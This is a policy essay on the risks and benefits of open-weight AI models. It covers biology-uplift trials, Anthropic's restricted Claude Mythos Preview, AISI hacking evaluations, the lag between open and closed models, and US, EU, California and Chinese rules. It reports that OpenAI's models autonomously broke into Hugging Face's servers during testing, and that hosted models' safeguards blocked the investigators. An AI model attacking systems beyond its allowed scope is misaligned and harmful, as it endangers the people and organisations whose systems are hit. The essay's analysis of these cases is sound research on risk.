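The best reply from supporters of containment is that two years without a disaster prove very little, because biological attacks were rare before language models existed. Mouton and colleagues cite a database with 36 biological attacks in 50 years, among more than 200,000 terrorist attacks of all kinds, and the typical biological attack killed nobody. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic attack was 1% a year and GPT-4-level models doubled it to 2%. The chance of two years without such an attack would fall only from 98% to 96%, so two quiet years are barely evidence against a doubling of the risk.

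People can also improve an old model with new tools, further training or more computation for each answer. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into one of Meta's open models is the best evidence of how much this can achieve. The resulting model scored about 9 points higher on Epoch's index than Meta's best model of that size, which is more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Someone who tested Meta's model only at release would therefore have seriously underestimated it. OpenAI's biology experiment had a similar limitation, because participants used GPT-4 without web browsing or data-analysis tools, which OpenAI said could have made it noticeably more useful. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around a model's safeguards, and that further training can weaken those safeguards. It recommends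 setting conditions that trigger a new evaluation, which would at least give defenders a warning.

Hong and colleagues' trial partly answers this objection. Many of the models in it already had the improvements in question, such as long reasoning before each answer, and were stronger overall than even DeepSeek's version of Meta's model. An old model upgraded with the improvements of 2023 to 2025 would therefore probably still have given beginners only modest help in the laboratory.

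The 2025 trial doesn't set an upper limit on how much later improvements could help. Hong and colleagues mention newer AI systems made for biology, which make fewer mistakes in analysing DNA sequences and writing laboratory instructions, and software that could connect a model to automated equipment. These tools address some of the problems that stopped participants in the trial. People are also getting better at using language models. Participants had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong.

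People can probably improve a GPT-4-level model only so much, because it has a fixed number of parameters and further training can't make room for everything a larger model knows. Improving the old model also matters less once people can download a better one. By 2026, an attacker had little reason to spend months improving Llama 3.1 when Kimi K2.6 was available for the same price.

### Measured and unmeasured benefits

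The benefits of open models should be judged by the same test as the harms. A company that uses a free model to summarise documents gains something, but it could have paid OpenAI to do the same job. The marginal benefit of the weights is what the company couldn't get from a paid service, or could get only at a higher price.

Kapoor and colleagues describe several benefits of this kind. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. Developers can adapt a model to a language that large companies serve badly. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later because nobody can withdraw the model, and they can study behaviour that a closed service would block, such as the spread of abusive language.

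These benefits are plausible, but Kapoor and colleagues mostly argue for them rather than measure them, and some have limits. Researchers tracing the source of a model's biases need its training data, which developers often keep secret even when they publish the weights. Open models can increase competition among companies that build AI products but do little to reduce concentration in chipmaking.

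The existing measurements are indirect. The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose, found that developers of major open models tended to disclose more than their closed competitors. Pan and Cheng cite a report that DeepSeek's methods cut the cost of language models by as much as 96%. That would help users everywhere, but a company that kept its weights closed could have made the same improvement. People have built 151,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, which shows that many developers find open weights useful but doesn't measure how much better off anyone is.

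Some of the evidence of risk is also evidence of benefit. The advice that helped novices grow cells six days sooner would help an honest student just as much, and there are far more honest students than bioterrorists. Many people have benefited modestly from GPT-4-level models, while the added harm that researchers have documented is small. The case for having kept these models closed is therefore weak, unless one gives great weight to a rare catastrophe that the experiments were too small to rule out.

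### When the makers report serious uplift

Not finding much help from the models of 2025 is good evidence that weaker models don't help much either, but it isn't good evidence about stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

By May 2026 anyone could download Kimi K2.6, a model well above GPT-4's level. It scores slightly higher than GPT-5, one of the models in the laboratory trial. The trial is therefore fairly direct evidence about what the open models of early 2026 could do for a beginner with training and tools similar to the participants'.

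A model that greatly helps novices plan a biological attack may not greatly help them with the laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials found notable gains when novices used Claude 4 models to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But participants in the laboratory trial could use the same model, and they completed the central tasks no more often than people without it. Anthropic may still have been right to be cautious, since a plan is part of an attack.

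Hacking has no laboratory work that a novice must do by hand, so a model that can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and run that code can carry out much of an attack itself. The modest marginal risk of GPT-4-level models is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a model such as Claude Mythos. The harm from such a model depends much more on whether defenders have repaired their systems before attackers get an equivalent.

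## How long the delay lasts and what defenders do with it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. It said it would not make the model generally available, and gave access to organisations that could use it to repair important code. This restricted release is the best test so far of the case for delay, because the defenders knew which ability to prepare for and much of their work is on the public record.

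### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser in Anthropic's own testing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic hadn't trained the model to do this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes the skill to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, so other developers' general-purpose models may well gain it too as they improve.

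Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, attributes the restriction to the fact that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and possibly causing severe harm. The independent developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

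The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was holding back. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve before April 2025.

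The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would get into a well-defended company's network. In April the model failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment. Anthropic reported that by late May AISI had seen the model finish both simulations.

### What the partners found

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing. The named partners at launch included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. More than 40 unnamed organisations also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more joined in June from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

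After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find two versions earlier.

Those numbers come from Anthropic and its partners, who all had reasons to publicise a success. Open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain, provides a better check on the model's work. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in more than 1,000 such projects as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. That is a good result for a machine searching unfamiliar code, but somebody still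 has to examine every report.

Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, has done the most thorough independent study. He used the public record of disclosed vulnerabilities to compare 13 large American firms in the programme with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the firms with access disclosed about 36 more vulnerabilities each per month than expected from the comparison, which more than doubled their output. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones.

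The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises the study, putting the gain at about 120% relative to Chinese firms but only about 40% relative to 26 large firms from elsewhere. The lower figure may be too low, because some of those 26 could be among the organisations that Anthropic didn't name. The higher figure relies on firms under different disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure changed around the launch.

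Mosk also found that, before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share later fell by about two thirds, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change. Most of the fall occurred because the firms disclosed more vulnerabilities. For example, if a firm went from disclosing 1,000 vulnerabilities to disclosing 2,200, and attackers exploited 14 in both cases, the share would drop from 1.4% to 0.6%, but its customers would be attacked through just as many vulnerabilities as before.

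His result is still reassuring. Publishing a flaw can tell attackers where to look, but publishing far more flaws didn't lead attackers to exploit more of them. When attackers get a similar model, they also won't be able to use the flaws that defenders have already removed, a benefit that can't yet appear in data from 2026.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Open-source projects had much more trouble keeping up. Coopersmith (2026) relayed Anthropic's figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 reported vulnerabilities that were high or critical in severity. Anthropic estimated that its scans had found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity, so those 75 repairs covered about 2% of them.

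The count was taken early and missed some repairs that maintainers had not announced. But Anthropic also admitted that a serious bug took two weeks to fix on average, that volunteers were already struggling with worthless AI-written reports, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

Mosk's large firms, by contrast, fixed reported flaws as quickly as before despite the extra work. They have paid security teams and can change their own code. Under those conditions, even a weaker model can help fix many flaws. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anybody could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in code they owned. That count isn't strictly comparable with the open-source one, since open-source repairs had to go through outside reviewers and volunteers, but the difference suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs held defenders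 back more than a lack of AI capability did.

A fix also does nothing until people install it. Mosk could see when firms issued fixes but not whether customers installed them, so he couldn't measure how much safer the software in use became.

### When could anyone download an equivalent?

The adaptation buffer ends when somebody publishes the weights of a model with the dangerous ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on individual hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months before it, but it was nearly seven months behind in the longer simulated attacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the individual tasks and by more than seven in "The Last Ones", one of the simulated attacks. In most of 2025,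 the lag was six to ten months.

AISI warned that this doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from November and February, before those jumps. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open models are weaker than they look. In *Import AI 465*, he takes their longer lag in simulated attacks as a sign that they generalise less well. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the answer, and AISI treats the lag in simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations.

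Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, allows a more direct comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint British and American tests of the model on "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards taking control when given 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

| Model | Weights | Average step reached, out of 32 | ExploitBench score |
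|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 57% |
| Leading US models in the Kimi K3 test | Closed | 28.5 | 76% |

The Mythos Preview scores come from separate tests, so small differences mean little. Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview's three in ten looks much better, but with so few attempts chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time. Writing exploits separates the models more clearly. Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. (The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying.)

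Moonshot published the weights soon afterwards, as TechInformed confirmed. Less than four months after Anthropic's announcement, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that sometimes takes over a small, poorly defended network by itself.

Zhipu's next model came closer to the frontier. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and at first gave it only to trusted partners, which added a small buffer. By late October it was openly available. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on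 cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview.

Two tests reported in November suggest the gap was closing. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. Mediafax reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals, while an OpenAI model available only to approved users achieved about 81%. The gap was wider on the harder of two scenarios, where DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's achieved 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

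The other test came from A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI security tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in invented web applications, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security ran every model inside the company's own system of four cooperating agents. Finding planted flaws in web applications is easier than taking over a browser.

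Neither comparison settles whether an open model has caught up with Mythos Preview, and A Security tested no Anthropic models. As of early December 2026, no open-weight model had clearly matched Mythos Preview. The buffer for its full ability has therefore lasted at least eight months, a little longer than AISI's range, and at least nine months for the launch partners who were using the model in March. The buffer for a cruder version of the same ability lasted less than four months.

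A closed model can also partly end the buffer if customers get around its safeguards. By the time of the Kimi K3 test, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones". OpenAI has since also kept some of its strongest hacking tools restricted, and in November it offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers.

### Which defences fit into a few months

A delay of a few months is useful for widely used software with a well-staffed maker. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after the patch if one comes sooner. A company that finishes a patch on day 80 therefore gives its users until about day 125 to install it. Even that slow repair takes only about four months, which fits into AISI's four to seven months. Browsers and phones that update themselves need much less time. No single round of repairs will fix every flaw, but each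 one leaves attackers with fewer to use.

Open-source projects may need longer, mostly because they have too few people to repair flaws. If volunteers can repair only so many flaws a month, paying for twice as many people would clear the backlog about as well as doubling the buffer.

Critical infrastructure is harder to update. A power company has to test an update before installing it on equipment people depend on, may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and may own machines whose maker no longer issues updates. Replacing those machines takes years. The company can add other defenses within months. Anthropic recommends several that don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time, such as stricter default settings, two-factor login, and logs good enough to reveal an intruder. These won't stop every attack by a model like Mythos Preview, but its success in a network without defenders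 shows how much an attacker gains when such defenses are missing.

A delay this short is mostly inadequate in biology. AISI measured only hacking and says its result can't be applied to other abilities, but open models also trail closed ones by months in general. A single DNA supplier can start screening its orders fairly quickly, but getting all suppliers to do so takes much longer. The US health department first published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and Kapoor and Narayanan were still asking for better screening in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

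Medical countermeasures take longer still. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, even with enormous funding and years of earlier research. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, and drugs that work against many viruses need long trials. But a government can buy masks and other protective equipment in a few months if factories have spare capacity.

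A delay of months therefore helps most in protecting well-maintained software from hacking. Most preparation for a pandemic has to begin before anyone builds the dangerous model, so early forecasts are more valuable than a late restriction.

### Can restrictions make the lead longer?

Kapoor and Narayanan expect non-proliferation to gain a few months at most. In their 2026 essay, they call efforts like Glasswing "important but insufficient." They want to extend AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They also want to reward experts for reporting flaws beyond those in technology companies' products.

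Anthropic's own numbers support them on this point. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of those. Governments weren't making up the difference. That month the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that models which dramatically accelerate cyber threats were only months away. Yet Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

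Anthropic is more hopeful that restrictions can lengthen the lead. Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future*, a critical commentary, singles the company out for its emphasis on export controls and limits on computing power. Anthropic also wants action against distillation. If Chinese developers had fewer chips and couldn't train on the outputs of American models, they would probably fall further behind.

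Any paying customer could collect GPT-4's answers, but only Anthropic's chosen partners could put questions to Mythos Preview. That may be one reason Kimi K3 did so much worse at writing exploits than its general reputation suggested. The Decoder also raises distillation as a possible explanation. A company that sells a model but blocks its answers about exploits would have weaker protection against distillation.

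But AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while the chip controls were in force and American companies were already hiding their models' reasoning. Better enforcement might reverse this, and the lag might have been even shorter without the controls. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards. Anthropic was planning for a buffer of about a year, and Kapoor and Narayanan for several months. With either buffer, the hospitals and volunteer maintainers outside the programme would need help immediately.

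### Defenders without access

Restricting a model also leaves some defenders with worse tools. Independent researchers who search for flaws for rewards didn't get Mythos Preview. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some firms outside the programme got more help from these researchers because the large firms in it needed less. That won't help a hospital much unless somebody pays researchers to examine the software it uses.

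The best-documented complaint came from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run commands on its servers, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that autonomous AI agents carried out the whole attack. The security team wanted to use a language model to reconstruct the agents' actions from more than 17,000 recorded events.

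The team first tried leading models through paid services, which blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

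Fortune (2026) noted that this part of the story got even more attention than the attack. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so the episode served its interests. But OpenAI, which later disclosed that its own models had made the attack during testing, confirmed that the security team was already using open-source models when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

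Hugging Face's team lacked permission to show the evidence to a stronger model, a problem that had little to do with the restriction on Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was good enough, though it was months behind the frontier. AI companies can reduce the permission problem by approving defenders in advance. Anthropic had begun to do so in May, with a programme that lifts some safeguards for security professionals it has verified. But a defender that hasn't applied before an attack may not have time to wait for approval, and would then need to fall back on an open model. A ban on publishing models as capable as GLM-5.2 would have taken that fallback away from Hugging Face without stopping the attack, which came from models inside OpenAI.

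## What governments have chosen to restrict

None of the main AI rules that governments wrote between 2023 and 2026 would have kept GPT-4-level models from spreading. Most apply only to models trained with more compute than GPT-4, and call for information from developers rather than requiring them to get permission. The European Union's threshold is lower, at about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, but developers of models above it may still publish the weights.

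| Rule | Threshold | Main duty | Open weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training, security and test results | Allowed; study ordered | Revoked January 2025 |
| NTIA advice, July 2024 | None | None | No restrictions for now | Advice only |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Safety plan, audits, no unreasonably risky release | Same duties | Vetoed September 2024 |
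| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test for and reduce serious risks | Same duties above the threshold, less paperwork below it | In force |
| US export rule, January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Licence to send weights abroad | Exempt | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety information, report incidents | Same duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to SB 53 | Same duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
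| US order, June 2026 | Leading hacking ability | Voluntary review before release | Exempt | In force; details unpublished |
| Chinese export list, October 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten | Licence to export weights | Automatic licence | Draft, with registration already required |

### The order of October 2023 and NTIA's advice

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They had to describe the training, how they protected the weights and how the model did in safety tests. Training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that compute, and no publicly known model had reached the threshold. The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

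The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The administration was therefore willing to set a threshold far below GPT-4's compute to address a particular danger, but it didn't do so for general language models.

The 2023 US executive order on AI required a study of open-weight models, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published on 30 July 2024. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, decide what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to act if one appeared.

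NTIA gave the most careful official answer to the question people had been asking since March 2023, but too late to keep GPT-4-level models from becoming widely available. Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B a week earlier, and DeepSeek-V2 had been online for nearly three months. If NTIA had recommended a ban, it could only have applied to later models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release model weights.

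### Two states drop their release bans

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, came closest to regulating the release of weights. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, yearly outside audits and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure.

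The bill made no exception for open weights, though the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have had no duties, and the original developer would have stayed responsible for what the new version could do. This rule avoided licensing thousands of hobbyists, which had been a problem with the Center for AI Policy's draft. But it also would have made publishing a very large model legally risky, and companies that release open models objected strongly.

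The bill would not have affected GPT-4-level models. It would also have become looser as chips improved, because a model had to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold to be covered. Scharre projected that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than $100 million from about the end of 2025.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but a law that addressed it would have had to cover many more models.

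A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and dropped the ban on risky releases. Developers above the threshold have to publish information about a new model when they release it. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

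### Europe's lower threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. When negotiators agreed on that figure in December 2023, the European Commission said it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

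Below the threshold, the Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from most of the technical documentation required for closed models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above the threshold, the exemption ends. Developers can still legally publish the weights, but doing so will make it harder to show that they have reduced the model's risks, because anyone can then retrain it.

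The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, such an order could stop further official downloads but could not affect copies already downloaded.

These duties began in August 2025, more than a year after the first GPT-4-level weights came out, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Among the early open models at that level, Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold compute, while DeepSeek-V2 and Phi-4 used a tenth of the threshold or less. The Act therefore puts its heaviest duties on Llama and few on the other two, although anyone can download all three and they are about equally capable. The Commission could in principle correct for this, because it may designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk.

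### The export rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the only American rule that directly restricted the movement of model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more to most other countries. The rule's main purpose was to keep China from obtaining the best American models.

The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there is no point in guarding a model weaker than one anybody can download. The threshold for control would therefore have risen each time somebody published a stronger open-weight model. The Center for AI Policy had planned to raise its threshold in the same way.

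The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces the figure 10²⁶, which remained in use after the withdrawal, from the 2023 order through the export rule to SB 53 and then to a Chinese draft.

### Why the thresholds are so high

Officials who set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 wanted to learn about the next generation of models, as Anderljung and colleagues had recommended that summer. Setting it above every existing model was also practical, because it affected only a few rich companies, required nobody to withdraw a product, and spared the government from reviewing thousands of harmless models.

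Governments chose to target frontier models. A government that wanted to keep GPT-4's abilities scarce would have set its first threshold well below 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and lowered it every year, and none did. If the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell by 3x to 9x a year, even the EU's threshold stopped covering the most compute-efficient way to reach that level after four to eight months, before negotiators had agreed on the number.

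By 2026 the American thresholds also no longer covered open models much stronger than GPT-4. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, close to the estimate for GPT-4. Kimi K3, one of these stronger models, therefore falls outside SB 53 and will fall outside the RAISE Act. The compute threshold still identifies the American companies at the frontier, as intended, but it is almost useless for finding the open-weight models that worry people most.

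### June 2026: closed models first

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security risks of advanced AI. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers who analysed it for AI developers, describe it as light-touch. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers before they release a frontier model, and it did not require developers to get a licence.

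The rest of the order would suit supporters of acceptance. It directed agencies to strengthen federal systems and critical infrastructure, share information about AI-related cyber threats and give state and local authorities better defensive tools. It also made prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers a priority.

Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These developers would have to disclose a model's risks before release but wouldn't need approval.

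The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that states could still regulate models after deployment. The federal requirements and the limits on state law would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

While Congress was discussing disclosure, the administration was already restricting particular closed models. The Commerce Department's export-control order had led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Gold (2026) reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI agreed, and that its chief executive told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

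Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called this a shift towards intervention for an administration that had begun by removing Biden's safety rules. The government could now delay a release, but only if the company kept control of its model and cooperated.

The same limit applies to a House bill that followed OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

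### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 that month made open weights an urgent subject in Washington. The model performed well enough to worry investors in American AI companies. Besides the distillation charge, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining advanced Nvidia chips. Officials began to consider restrictions on Chinese open models.

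On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would hurt competition or send innovation abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others among the signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later.

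Most signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and both Nvidia and Meta publish their own models. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* adds that many supporters wanted to weaken the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatures are therefore poor evidence that publishing stronger weights is safe, though these interests don't make the letter's argument wrong.

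Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest, because cheap Chinese models put pressure on their prices. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Publicly, Anthropic opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, as did Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (28 July 2026). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models.

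The New York Times also reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a general ban, for national security reasons. A targeted ban could keep American companies and cloud providers from offering a particular Chinese model. This would reduce its use by honest businesses, the customers that American and Chinese companies compete for. A criminal could still download the weights from a website outside the United States.

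### The exemption of 4 August

On 4 August administration officials described the new review framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It would cover closed American models with leading cybersecurity and hacking abilities, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Developers would submit these models for testing before release. The review was voluntary, but executives thought skipping it would be risky because a model might later cause trouble.

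Open-weight models were exempt from the US tests. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption included Chinese models and called it a setback for Amodei. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, praised open-source AI at a security conference and argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and become obsolete within 48 hours.

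The exemption makes practical sense for China, since Moonshot has little reason to volunteer its models for American testing. It is harder to defend for American companies, because a developer can repair a flaw in a closed model's safeguards after release but can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. If only one kind of model was going to be tested for safety before release, it should have been the open kind.

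Officials may have seen the problem, since they told the meeting they were considering adding open-weight models later, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. They also intended to keep the framework private, which drew complaints from both parties. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system with unclear coverage. The framework was still unpublished then, so people outside the government could not check whether the exemption still stood.

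### Promoting American models and limiting Chinese computing

On 1 September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans. It would promote the use of American open models at home and abroad and require regular public warnings about models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, condemned this as a double standard. The bill does treat the two kinds of model differently, but it relies on promotion and warnings and bans neither.

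The government could also put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would require American firms to get a licence before exporting to them. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it hadn't done so by mid-October. Washington was relying instead on support for American competitors and bans in government procurement, while American companies improved their defences against distillation. The Manhattan Institute suggested going further by letting AI companies that promised regular open-weight releases cooperate against distillation without breaking antitrust law.

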